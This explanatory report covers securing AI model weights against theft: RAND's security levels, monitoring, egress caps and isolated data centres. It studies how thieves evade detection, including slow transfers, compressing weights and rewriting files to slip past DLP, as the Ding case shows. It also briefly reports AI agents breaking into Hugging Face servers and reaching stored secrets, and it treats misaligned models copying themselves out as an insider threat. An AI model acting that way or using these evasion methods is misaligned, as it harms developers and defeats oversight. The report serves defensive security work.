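# Protecting AI model weights from theft: outbound-transfer limits, separate cloud accounts and confidential computing

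## What are model weights, and how could someone steal them?

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training starts the weights at random values and adjusts them step by step until the model's predictions fit its training data. What the model can do afterwards, from writing code to refusing a request, depends on the weights' final values. A saved copy of the weights, made during or after training, is called a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it.

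*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US non-profit research organisation RAND, is the standard work on protecting them. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time. RAND argues for guarding the weights above all else because running a stolen model costs far less than training one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million, not counting the research behind them. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). RAND put inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). These are 2024 prices, but the argument holds as long as training costs far more than inference.

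### Why a copy is worth stealing

Stealing the weights can let a thief get around the developer's safeguards. The developer's servers log queries, filter out dangerous ones and cut off abusive accounts, but a stolen copy runs on the thief's machines, without these protections. Training the model to refuse certain requests builds a safeguard into the weights themselves, but a short round of further training (fine-tuning) can remove it. There is also a commercial motive for theft. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a competitor could reuse, fine-tune or sell access to a stolen model at negligible marginal cost.

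Theft also undercuts the developer's safety testing, because a stolen model would be in the same position as one whose weights were published. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing tests suit models that stay behind a developer's interface and miss risks that appear once outsiders hold the weights. Only one of the 37 open-weight model families they reviewed met all four of the testing approaches they propose.

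Once a file of model weights leaks, nobody can recall it. Leading models have already leaked once or twice, depending on how one counts. RAND cites press reports of leaks involving a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

### How large the file is

The size follows from one multiplication:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte (TB, or 10¹² bytes) at one byte per parameter, 2 TB at two bytes, and 500 gigabytes at half a byte. Engineers choose the precision, and lowering it reduces accuracy somewhat. A defender should therefore plan around the smallest version a thief would accept, which may be much smaller than the file on disk. Checkpoints from the middle of a training run are often several times larger because they also hold data the training program needs to resume, but a thief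 who only wants to run the model doesn't need that data.

Source code is far smaller than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up on protecting the techniques behind AI models, that a complete custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines. At roughly 40 bytes a line, 50,000 lines take up 2 megabytes, and a 1 TB weight file is half a million times that size. Some ideas are smaller still. Participants in the researchers' workshop thought that the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The researchers conclude that ideas lack the natural "size defense" that weights have.

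That defence works on networks. It does very little against somebody with a bag, since a drive holding several terabytes fits in a pocket.

### Where the weights live, and who can reach them

During training, the weights sit in the memory of a large cluster of processors and change constantly. The people who can reach them are the engineers running the job, the cluster's administrators and the data-centre staff. Jain and colleagues consider this the better-protected stage because developers confine training to a few tightly managed clusters.

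The training program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that a crash does not lose the whole run. As these copies accumulate in storage, the people whose access matters come to include anyone with read permission, the storage administrators and whoever manages the encryption keys. A separate checklist from RAND recommends backing weights up regularly in secure locations, which protects against loss, but each backup is another copy to guard.

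Researchers then fine-tune the model, test it and study its internals. Most of this work does not require direct access to the weights file, so a developer can offer an interface that runs experiments on the weights without giving researchers a copy. Some experts interviewed by RAND insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

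Weights are most exposed during inference, when the model is answering customers. The finished weights are copied to many servers and stay in their memory for as long as the service runs. Encrypting the stored file does not protect these copies, because the processor has to work on the unencrypted numbers. Much of the hardware is also rented. As Jain and colleagues describe it, the developer controls the software while the cloud company owns the servers and the wiring between them, so the possible attackers include the cloud company's staff, other customers on shared equipment and anyone who can physically touch the machines. The three researchers are proposing their own defence for this stage, which gives them some reason to stress the danger, but the division of ownership they describe is ordinary cloud practice.

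Some copies of the weights go to a partner's cloud or to an organisation that runs the model on its own premises. The security of the weights then also depends on the partner's administrators, suppliers and security habits.

### The main routes of theft

RAND catalogued 38 ways to attack model weights, in nine categories, and found real-world precedents for the vast majority. Most of the attacks relevant to the controls in the following sections use one of five broad routes.

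**Stolen credentials.** A thief with an employee's password or access key looks like that employee to the storage system. RAND's examples suggest that credentials can be cheap to get. For $400 a month, criminals rent out phishing services that defeat common forms of multi-factor authentication, and public software packages have contained dozens of administrator keys for the Amazon cloud accounts of companies and universities.

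**An attacker can compromise a server** that holds weights or can reach them by exploiting a software flaw to run code on it. Flaws unknown to the software's maker, called zero-days, sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and an earlier RAND study found that outsiders take a median of five years to detect one after an exploit developer discovers it. The intruder can also be an AI agent. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) describes how agents running on OpenAI's models executed code on 41 production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained access to hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

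**An insider**, such as an employee or contractor, may already have the access that an outsider would have to steal. Money or blackmail can motivate an insider, and a foreign intelligence service can also place its own candidate in a job. RAND's experts disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

Attackers can also go through the **supply chain**, meaning a supplier of software, equipment or services. The thieves who hacked the US retailer Target got in through its heating and ventilation contractor. AI developers depend on a lot of open-source code, and experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks through such software as feasible even for weak attackers.

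**Physical removal** means that someone carries out a drive or a whole server. RAND's physical category also covers planted devices and, in the most extreme cases, armed break-ins and military takeover.

Attackers usually combine several of these methods. For example, they might use a phished password to get onto one machine and a software flaw to get onto the next, until they reach the weights. Unless someone carries the hardware out, they then have to move something like a terabyte across a network boundary, and the file's size helps the defender at this step.

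An outsider can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights file. In distillation, the outsider sends the model huge numbers of queries and trains another model, with different weights, on the answers. The NSA, FBI and CISA say six China-based firms ran such campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Even without distillation, protecting weights only delays others from matching a model's abilities. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, notes that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it.

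### RAND's five security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each based on the kind of operation a system at that level should withstand.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
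| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's security levels are cumulative and cover insiders only from SL3 up, so reaching SL2 gives a company no particular basis for claiming it can withstand theft by its own staff. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the attackers that its level covers (at SL4, most of their operations). For a system at SL5, RAND requires only a plausible claim that it can. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. A draft standard for SL5 now exists.

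The upper security levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them as a whole. RAND's interviewees largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everybody to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is thin evidence for an exact level, but it is consistent with Anthropic's August risk report, which put nation-state attackers with novel zero-day chains outside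 the scope of its current safeguards.

### Which control answers which route

The rest of this report refers often to four controls. Two of them concern egress, meaning data that leaves a network or data centre. The first is flagging, which relies on data-loss prevention (DLP) tools. These tools inspect or measure data movements, and they raise an alarm or block the transfer if it breaks a rule or looks unusual. The second is an egress cap, an enforced limit on how much data of any kind can leave in a given time. Anthropic has adopted a control of this kind.

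Account separation divides the work among cloud accounts. Each account has its own cloud resources, permissions, keys and logs, which other accounts cannot access unless its owner allows it. An enclave is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. It supports attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the code and configuration the machine is running. A developer can check this report and withhold the key to the weights from a machine that fails.

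RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, which uses enclaves to protect data while a machine works on it, though in mid-2024 RAND did not yet consider it ready for production. The experts argued heatedly over limits on output. Some called the limits incredibly useful, while others called them both ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work.

| Route | Control that addresses it | What still gets through |
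|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Account separation, backed by flagging and an egress cap | Credentials for the account that holds the weights, used slowly |
| Compromised server | Egress cap and flagging; an enclave if the intruder controls only the host | Flaws in the code inside the enclave |
| Insider | Account separation, flagging and egress cap | People who administer the controls themselves |
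| Cloud operator or neighbouring customer | Enclave | Physical attacks on the hardware |
| Supply chain | Attestation, in part; egress cap | Flaws in approved code or in the hardware |
| Physical removal of drives | None of the four; guards and encrypted storage | Drives stolen along with their keys |
| Distillation through queries | None of the four | Abilities, without the weights |
| Ideas in people's heads | None of the four | Anything that fits in a conversation |

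## How does monitoring spot a suspicious transfer, and what does it miss?

Monitoring is meant to detect stolen weights leaving the network while the transfer is still under way. It requires good records and a person or script to act on them in time.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Its control SC-7(10), *Prevent Exfiltration*, has two parts: "Prevent the exfiltration of information" and "Conduct exfiltration tests", at a frequency the organisation chooses. NIST's discussion of the control covers both accidental and deliberate leaks. Among other techniques, NIST suggests disconnecting external network interfaces that nobody explicitly needs, and analysing traffic for "deviations from the volume and types of traffic expected". It does not specify how large a deviation has to be. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*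 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the top security level, written as a set of additions to this catalogue.

### The records

Most volume monitoring starts with network flow logs. For each connection, a flow log records the two addresses, the start and end times, and the number of bytes sent each way. It doesn't record the contents, so it is small enough for a company to keep for months.

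The domain name system (DNS) turns a website's name into a numerical address. DNS logs list the names that each machine looked up before connecting. An analyst can use them to help match addresses in the flow log to names, and to notice when a server that normally contacts a handful of internal services suddenly looks up a file-sharing site.

The storage system's access logs show which account read which file, when, and how much of it. For a stored checkpoint, these logs provide the earliest warning available, because a thief has to read the file before sending it anywhere. They don't help if the thief copies the weights from the memory of a server already running the model.

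Endpoint agents are small programs on laptops and servers that report local activity, such as a copy to a USB drive or an upload through a browser. Unlike network equipment, an agent can check a file before anyone encrypts it. An intruder with full control of the machine may be able to switch the agent off, so a good system also raises an alert when an agent stops reporting.

A single record is rarely enough to show whether a transfer is suspicious. An account that reads a 1 TB checkpoint from storage at two in the morning may be running a routine job, and 1 TB leaving a server half an hour later may be a planned copy to another data centre. The events are much more suspicious if both trace back to an account that has never accessed that checkpoint before. The monitoring system therefore collects the records in one place and matches them by account, machine and time.

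### From a record to an alarm

To find unusual transfers, the software needs a picture of the usual ones. It adds up the outbound bytes per day for each user, machine and destination over the last month, say, and works out the average and the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical day lies from the average). Each new day then gets a score:

score = (today's volume − average) ÷ standard deviation

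A server might send an average of 20 GB a day to outside addresses, with a standard deviation of 5 GB. If the company sets the alarm at a score of 4, meaning four standard deviations above the average, it goes off at 40 GB. A thief who copies out a 1 TB file in one day, on top of the usual traffic, produces a score of 200, which is obvious even without a statistical test.

Real traffic is light on most days and very heavy on a few, so engineers often use percentiles instead of averages. They may also combine several weak signs, such as a new destination or an odd hour, into one anomaly score.

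All of this depends on history, which a new employee doesn't have, so the best the software can do is compare that person with colleagues in similar jobs. A baseline that updates itself can miss a slow increase in outbound volume, because the average rises too. Normal behavior is also hard to define for AI agents, since an agent's workload can change completely from one task to the next. This matters because Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models that might try to copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider threat.

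The right response to an alert depends on how likely the alert is to be correct and how much harm a mistake would do. The system can block the transfer or hold it until a second person approves it. Holding suits weights because legitimate transfers of them are rare and planned. The system can also revoke the account's credentials and cut the machine off the network. This stops the thief from trying another route, but a false alarm could halt a training run or take down a service that customers are using.

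A connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer 1 TB in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, and flow logs often arrive several minutes late. By the time someone reads an alert, the theft may well be over. An egress cap slows the transfer enough for a person to respond.

### Inspecting content and counting bytes

DLP tools can also inspect the contents of a transfer. They search for patterns such as credit card numbers, read confidentiality labels, or compare a file's fingerprint (a short number computed from its contents) with those of protected files. Mendix's *SC-07 (10) System and Communications Protection* reproduces an older edition of NIST's discussion, which mentions firewalls that look inside network traffic and check that it follows the expected format.

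Encryption interferes with these checks. Most web traffic is unreadable to anyone between the sender and the destination. A company can route its employees' traffic through a gateway that decrypts it, inspects it and encrypts it again, but this fails if a thief encrypts the file before sending it. Removing the outer layer of encryption then leaves what look like random bytes, which match no pattern or fingerprint.

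A 1 TB checkpoint is still 1 TB after encryption, so a flow log records its full size. An encrypted tunnel can hide the final destination or mix the stolen data with ordinary traffic, but the total number of bytes leaving the machine remains visible. Only shrinking the model reduces that total, so thresholds should be based on the size of the smallest version worth stealing.

### Why most alerts are false

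Suppose a company's machines make 100,000 outbound transfers a day, and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. That gives 100 false alerts a day. Suppose also that one real theft happens every 1,000 days and that the detector catches it. In those 1,000 days the company gets 100,000 false alerts and one true one, so:

chance that an alert is a theft = 1 ÷ (1 + 100,000) ≈ 0.001%

Practically every alert is a false alarm, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of innocent transfers. Only a lower false-alarm rate would change this, because in this example the detector already catches every theft. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, 100 alerts a day take nearly 17 hours, which is full-time work for two people. They can expect to find nothing for almost three years, and by the day of the theft they would probably no longer be reading the alerts closely.

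A company can set a much better alert rule for weights than for most secrets, because few machines hold weights and the file is enormous. Suppose it now raises an alert only when one of those machines sends more than 40 GB outside the company in a day, and exempts copies approved in advance. Perhaps one innocent transfer a week still triggers an alert. The table compares this rule with the original one and with a detector ten times as precise.

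| Rule | False alerts in 1,000 days | Share of alerts that are thefts |
|---|---|---|
| All transfers, 0.1% false alarms | 100,000 | 1 in 100,001 |
| All transfers, 0.01% false alarms | 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 |
| Over 40 GB from machines with weights, one false alarm a week | about 143 | about 1 in 144 |

The figures are illustrative, but most of the gain comes from ignoring transfers that could not be a theft of weights. With one alert a week, an analyst can spend an afternoon investigating each one.

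The narrow rule works only if the company has a complete list of the machines that hold weights. RAND's checklist of controls includes a central inventory of models in production, and it recommends storing weights in isolation on secure servers and keeping them off local devices. The rule doesn't cover copies on unlisted machines, such as one that a researcher left on a test server or one that a thief moved there. The company should therefore also flag large transfers from a listed machine to an unlisted one, even inside its own network.

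Real thefts are too rare for a company to learn from experience what share of them its detector would catch. It can run the exfiltration tests in SC-7(10) instead. Staff can send out a dummy file the size of a checkpoint, see whether the alarm goes off and time the response. They should test slow transfers as well as fast ones.

### The patient thief

A thief who knows or guesses the threshold can stay below it. If the thief adds 10 GB a day to the example server's usual 20 GB, the score is 2, half the alarm threshold. At that rate, stealing 1 TB takes 100 days.

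Lowering the threshold to a score of 2 would cause more false alerts. If daily volumes follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary days score that high, so a company with 1,000 such servers would get about 23 false alerts a day.

Adding up the traffic over a longer period works better. Random variation partly cancels out over many days, while the stolen data keeps accumulating. After *n* days at *d* GB a day, the thief has taken *n* × *d* GB, while the standard deviation of the server's ordinary total has grown only to 5√*n* GB. The score for the whole period is therefore:

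score after *n* days = *d*√*n* ÷ 5

At 10 GB a day, the score reaches 4 on the fourth day, when the thief has 40 GB. At 1 GB a day, it takes 400 days, and the thief has 400 GB by then. To take the full terabyte without setting off the alarm, the thief would have to slow down to about 0.4 GB a day for 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, and few people would still want the model by then.

This is the best case for the defender, because it assumes that the server's normal average never changes and that one day's traffic doesn't affect the next day's. At an AI company, a new product could double a server's traffic within a week. The defender would then have to measure the baseline again, and the new baseline would include whatever the thief is sending. The thief can also spread the transfer over many machines. Cumulative monitoring makes slow theft harder, but it can't guarantee a limit on what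 gets out. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want a physical limit on bandwidth that holds even if other security measures fail.

### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Google already had much of this monitoring in place when one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, began taking confidential files. Ding joined the company in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train its large AI models. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google's data loss prevention (DLP) system logged certain transfers, and the company also recorded employees' uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Automated tools and analysts regularly reviewed a database of logins and badge scans. If an employee's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another, Google's security team received an "Impossible Location Signal".

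According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The charges concerned chip designs and data-centre software, not model weights. The Department of Justice's earlier *Indictment* (2024) lists specifications for two versions of the TPU, Google's own AI chip, and for the software that assigns work to the chips. Prosecutors said at trial that 105 of the documents were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

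No alarm stopped Ding, likely for two reasons. First, his job gave him legitimate access to the material, so opening it looked like work. Second, he copied the contents of the files into new documents in another format instead of uploading the originals. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleges that he evaded Google's DLP systems this way. A tool that recognises files by fingerprint or label would probably miss such copies.

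The daily amounts were also too small for any workable volume threshold to catch. A thousand files over 346 days is about three a day. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the total at more than 2,000 pages. Even at a generous 1 MB a page, 2,000 pages is 2 GB, or about 6 MB a day.

Google did catch a later upload, which Ding made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while in China. Within six days, a Google investigator was questioning him about it. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy. He didn't mention the earlier uploads or the two Chinese technology companies he had become involved with. Evidence at trial showed that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which places the download after he signed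 the statement.

Google found the rest because it learned, on about 29 December, that Ding had presented himself as the chief executive of a start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. It suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China.

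Google's logs had held evidence of the theft, some of it for 19 months, but the monitoring had not flagged it. When an alert did go off in December, Google at first interviewed Ding and had him sign a promise. Searching his full upload history then could have exposed the theft three weeks earlier, before he resigned.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. In his ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported,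 yet Ding got past Google's monitoring for almost a year.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Sentences for this kind of theft vary widely. Chenguang Gong, an engineer, took more than 3,600 files, including technology for detecting missile launches, from a Southern California company outside the AI industry. He received 46 months for a single count, according to the Department of Justice.

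### Why code and designs are harder to protect

Ding's files were small, and so is most of what an AI company wants to keep secret apart from the weights. The 40 GB threshold in the example above would have to be 20,000 times lower for a 2 MB training pipeline to trigger it, and ordinary email attachments would then trigger it too.

Access patterns don't help much in detecting source code theft either. An unfamiliar account reading a whole checkpoint stands out because hardly anyone needs a personal copy of the weights, but engineers copy source code to their own machines every day because they can't work without it. Google had already restricted the most sensitive files to employees whose jobs involved them, including Ding.

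A thief can get around content inspection by encrypting or rewriting the material. Endpoint agents can make this harder by tracking text as someone copies it from one program to another, but they can't detect or prevent a photograph of the screen.

For code and designs, a company has to rely more on limiting how much any one person can open and on monitoring people as well as data. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff sensitivity, with monitoring that ranges from periodic checks to intensive observation of people who work with the most closely guarded systems. Logs are still useful for investigating afterwards. Once Google had a reason to look at Ding's history, the records led to his personal account, where the FBI found more than 1,000 of Google's files in January 2024.

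## How much time does a limit on outbound data buy?

Unlike an alert, a daily cap on outbound data doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft. Once the day's allowance is used up, nothing more can leave that day. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing model answers, points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. The cap also doesn't require a baseline of normal traffic.

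This holds only if the intruder can't change the cap. Someone who controls a server can change any limit set in its software, so the developer has to enforce the cap on separate equipment where data leaves the network, or use a slow link. A link of 100 megabits a second can carry about 1.08 TB a day at most, even if an intruder controls every machine behind it. Thiergart and colleagues want a hardware limit on data leaving the "Weight Enclave", their draft standard's term for an isolated subnetwork that holds the weights. They leave each organisation to set the limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

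A cap is also easy to check. A program that counts bytes and stops transfers at a set total can be short enough for an engineer to read in an afternoon, while a detection system with hundreds of rules would take longer.

A developer can't set a limit on outbound data below what its customers need, so how long the limit would delay a theft depends on the size of the model's weights compared with the amount of data the model has to send out.

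### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at a non-profit, made this comparison in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Greenblatt started from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that a developer gets the most out of its computing budget by training a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. He guessed that a company's best model would generate at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens for users as it saw in training, and perhaps far fewer. A company that generated many more than that would be spending so much on running the model that it should have trained a better one instead. Together, the rule and the guess imply that the number of tokens a top model generates in its lifetime should be within a few powers of ten of its number of parameters.

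A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, might generate another 20 trillion tokens for users over its lifetime. At 2 bytes per token, that is 40 TB of text, or 20 to 40 times the size of the weights, which take up 1 or 2 TB. For most secrets, the ratio is far too high for a limit on outbound data to help, since a company sends out millions of times more data than its most valuable document contains.

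Several things could reduce the outflow further. Most of the tokens a model processes are in the prompts, which come in and don't have to go out. The model's intermediate reasoning can stay inside, and so can the rejected drafts when a system writes several answers and picks one. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in an adjoining zone with its own limit. Thiergart and colleagues similarly recommend placing data-intensive systems inside the Weight Enclave and stripping reasoning from answers before they cross the boundary.

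Greenblatt considered a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. At 2 bytes a token, that is 1,600 TB, or 16 times the size of the weights. If the company could compress the output to a tenth of a bit per token, which Greenblatt called optimistic, the books would take up 10 TB, and a thief who replaced all of that output with weights would get only a tenth of the model.

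The argument applies to a company's best model. Companies also build smaller, cheaper models to serve far more traffic. These produce much more output relative to the size of their weights, so an outbound limit high enough to allow that output would delay theft less.

### Building a single exit

A cap on one cable doesn't protect the weights if they can leave by another route. Greenblatt therefore sketched a data centre with one entrance for people, electricity and data, thick concrete everywhere else, and a metal cage that blocks radio signals. In this design, nothing leaves after training starts except staff, whom guards search and scan on the way out. Staff work in groups of, for example, five so that they can watch one another.

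Most of the safeguards are on the outgoing cable. Optical splitters copy its signal to several independent meters, so an attacker would have to defeat all of them at once. The company could build some of the meters from unusual hardware, in case ordinary chips contain a backdoor, and keep them off the internet, with displays that someone reads in person. Some of the incoming cables could be physically one-way. The outgoing cable would be physically slow, so copying the weights would take a long time even if every meter failed. Engineers would also have to deal with side channels, such as information carried in the timing of messages, which counting bytes wouldn't detect.

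Training can take place in a different building with an even tighter limit on outbound data, since a model in training doesn't serve customers. Someone then has to carry the finished weights to the building that does, under guard, because the storage device is very valuable and small enough to fit in a pocket.

Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that a scheme like this could fairly cheaply guarantee that attackers can't get the weights without defeating the building's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even with no guarantee. These are one person's guesses. Greenblatt disclaimed any expertise in security and estimated that 30 to 50 hours of thinking went into the proposal.

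### What the traffic looks like now

Rough estimates from early 2026 put both OpenAI's daily text output and the size of a frontier model's weights at about 1 TB. A higher set of estimates puts both the daily output of each data centre and the size of the weights at 1 to 10 TB. In the middle of the range for either set, a cap just large enough to serve customers would let a thief take the whole model in about a day, if the thief could use the full cap.

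The companies' own figures fit the higher estimates better. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its programming interfaces (APIs), through which other companies' software uses its models, processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave about 22 billion for its own model APIs, and by October the number was nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. These totals mix prompts with answers. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many companies' models, suggests that perhaps a tenth of the tokens are output. At 2 bytes each:

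| Company and month | Tokens a minute | Estimated output a day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | over 15 billion | about 4 TB |
| Google, July 2026 | about 22 billion | about 6 TB |
| Google, October 2026 | nearly 32 billion | about 9 TB |

The one-tenth share is a guess, and the OpenAI figure leaves out ChatGPT. The totals also cover every model and every site. If a company spread 9 TB a day evenly over ten sites, each could have a cap of about 1 TB. These lower caps don't help against a thief who has broken into all ten sites, because the thief can take a different tenth of the file from each and is limited only by the sum of the caps.

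Greenblatt's forecast of traffic has held up fairly well. A later addition to the proposal estimated that GPT-6 would produce 200 trillion tokens over six months, based on a remark by OpenAI's chief executive about the company's daily output. At the March rate, OpenAI's APIs would produce about 390 trillion in that time across all its models. The forecast of 100 TB of weights looks much too high, at least judging by what companies have disclosed. Elon Musk has put Grok 4 at three trillion parameters and Grok 5 at six trillion, which implies between 1.5 and 6 TB, and Anthropic has described its weights as "multi-terabyte".

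Traffic grew as expected but the weights apparently didn't, which is bad for the defender. Six months of output at 4 TB a day is over 700 TB, hundreds of times the size of a model of a few terabytes. To keep a model's lifetime output below the size of its weights, as in the example of the 8 billion books, the developer would have to compress the output well over a hundredfold or spread the traffic over many models. The 25% guess therefore looks optimistic. The 60% guess has held up better, and Anthropic now uses an egress cap.

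### The arithmetic of a slow theft

A thief can rarely use the whole allowance. Two formulas from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, show what difference this makes:

*T* = *M* × *c* ÷ *R*

chance of escaping notice = (1 − *p*)^*T*

*M* is the size of the weights, *c* is the fraction of that size left after the thief compresses them, and *R* is how much data the thief can smuggle out per day. The theft then takes *T* days, and *p* is the chance that the defender notices it on any given day.

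Suppose the weights take up 2 TB, the cap is 1 TB a day and the thief can use 1% of it, or 10 GB a day. Without compression (*c* = 1), the theft takes 200 days. If the defender has a 2% chance of noticing each day, the chance that the thief goes unnoticed for all 200 days is 0.98^200, or about 2%.

Brown and colleagues found that a thief could shrink weights to between a sixteenth and a hundredth of their size with little loss of ability, though the models they tested most fully were over a hundred times smaller than a trillion-parameter one. This changes the example completely:

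| Size of the stolen copy | Days needed | Chance of escaping notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (full size) | 200 | about 2% |
| 125 GB (one sixteenth) | 12.5 | about 78% |
| 20 GB (one hundredth) | 2 | about 96% |

A developer that bases its cap on the size of the file on disk may think it has more than six months when it has less than two weeks.

The formula treats *p* as fixed, which Brown and colleagues list as a limitation, since a thief who sends more data is presumably easier to notice. Suppose instead that the daily risk rises in proportion to the data sent, so that *p* = *k* × *R* for some constant *k*. As long as *p* is small, the chance of escaping notice is then approximately:

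e^(−*k* × *M* × *c*)

*R* cancels out. In the full-size example, sending ten times as much per day takes 20 days at a daily risk of 20%, which leaves the thief about a 1% chance of finishing undetected. Sending a tenth as much takes 2,000 days at a daily risk of 0.2%, and the chance is again about 2%. Under this assumption, sending more slowly barely improves the thief's chance, but shrinking the file improves it a great deal. Real alarms often have a threshold below which small flows carry hardly any risk, and in that case sending slowly does help.

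### How much of the cap can a thief use?

The 1% in the example is an assumption, and the rest of the example depends on it. Greenblatt gave two reasons to expect a small share. First, faking a huge amount of customer traffic for months would be hard, even for someone who had thoroughly hacked the data centre. Second, if the thief hid data in answers to real customers, the answers might be strange enough for people to complain, although it is still uncertain how much data an ordinary answer can carry unnoticed.

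*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining a cap on outbound data with a rule that every message leaving an inference server must match an incoming request. A hacked server then can't start a transfer by itself, so the thief needs outside accomplices or accounts to keep sending requests.

Spare capacity is a bigger problem than the 1% suggests. Demand varies during the day, so a cap that never delays an answer has to be well above average demand. If customers use 700 GB of a 1 TB daily allowance, a thief can use the other 300 GB without slowing anyone down. Stealing the full 2 TB would then take under a week, and stealing a copy one sixteenth the size would take ten hours.

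One remedy is an allowance that grows at a steady rate up to a fixed maximum and shrinks with each byte that leaves. If the allowance grows by 750 GB a day and is capped at 50 GB, at most 800 GB can leave in any 24 hours, but traffic in a busy minute can still be far above the average. The defender should also investigate any day when traffic stays close to the limit, because real customers' traffic drops while they sleep.

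What the customers receive matters even more. Brown and colleagues considered a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 TB, and assumed that the thief controls up to 200,000 accounts and can use up to a tenth of the data sent to them. At those upper limits, their figures for a typical user's daily consumption give the following times:

| What each user receives in a day | Time for the full weights | Time for a copy of 1/32 the size |
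|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4½ hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | under 4 hours | 7 minutes |

A company that sends out video needs so much bandwidth that a cap on its total traffic would be too high to protect the weights. Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on its own servers, with a limit sized for text, and producing images, sound and video on other machines. The limit then applies to traffic between the two groups. A single model that generates video directly can't be split up this way.

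### Changing the weights themselves

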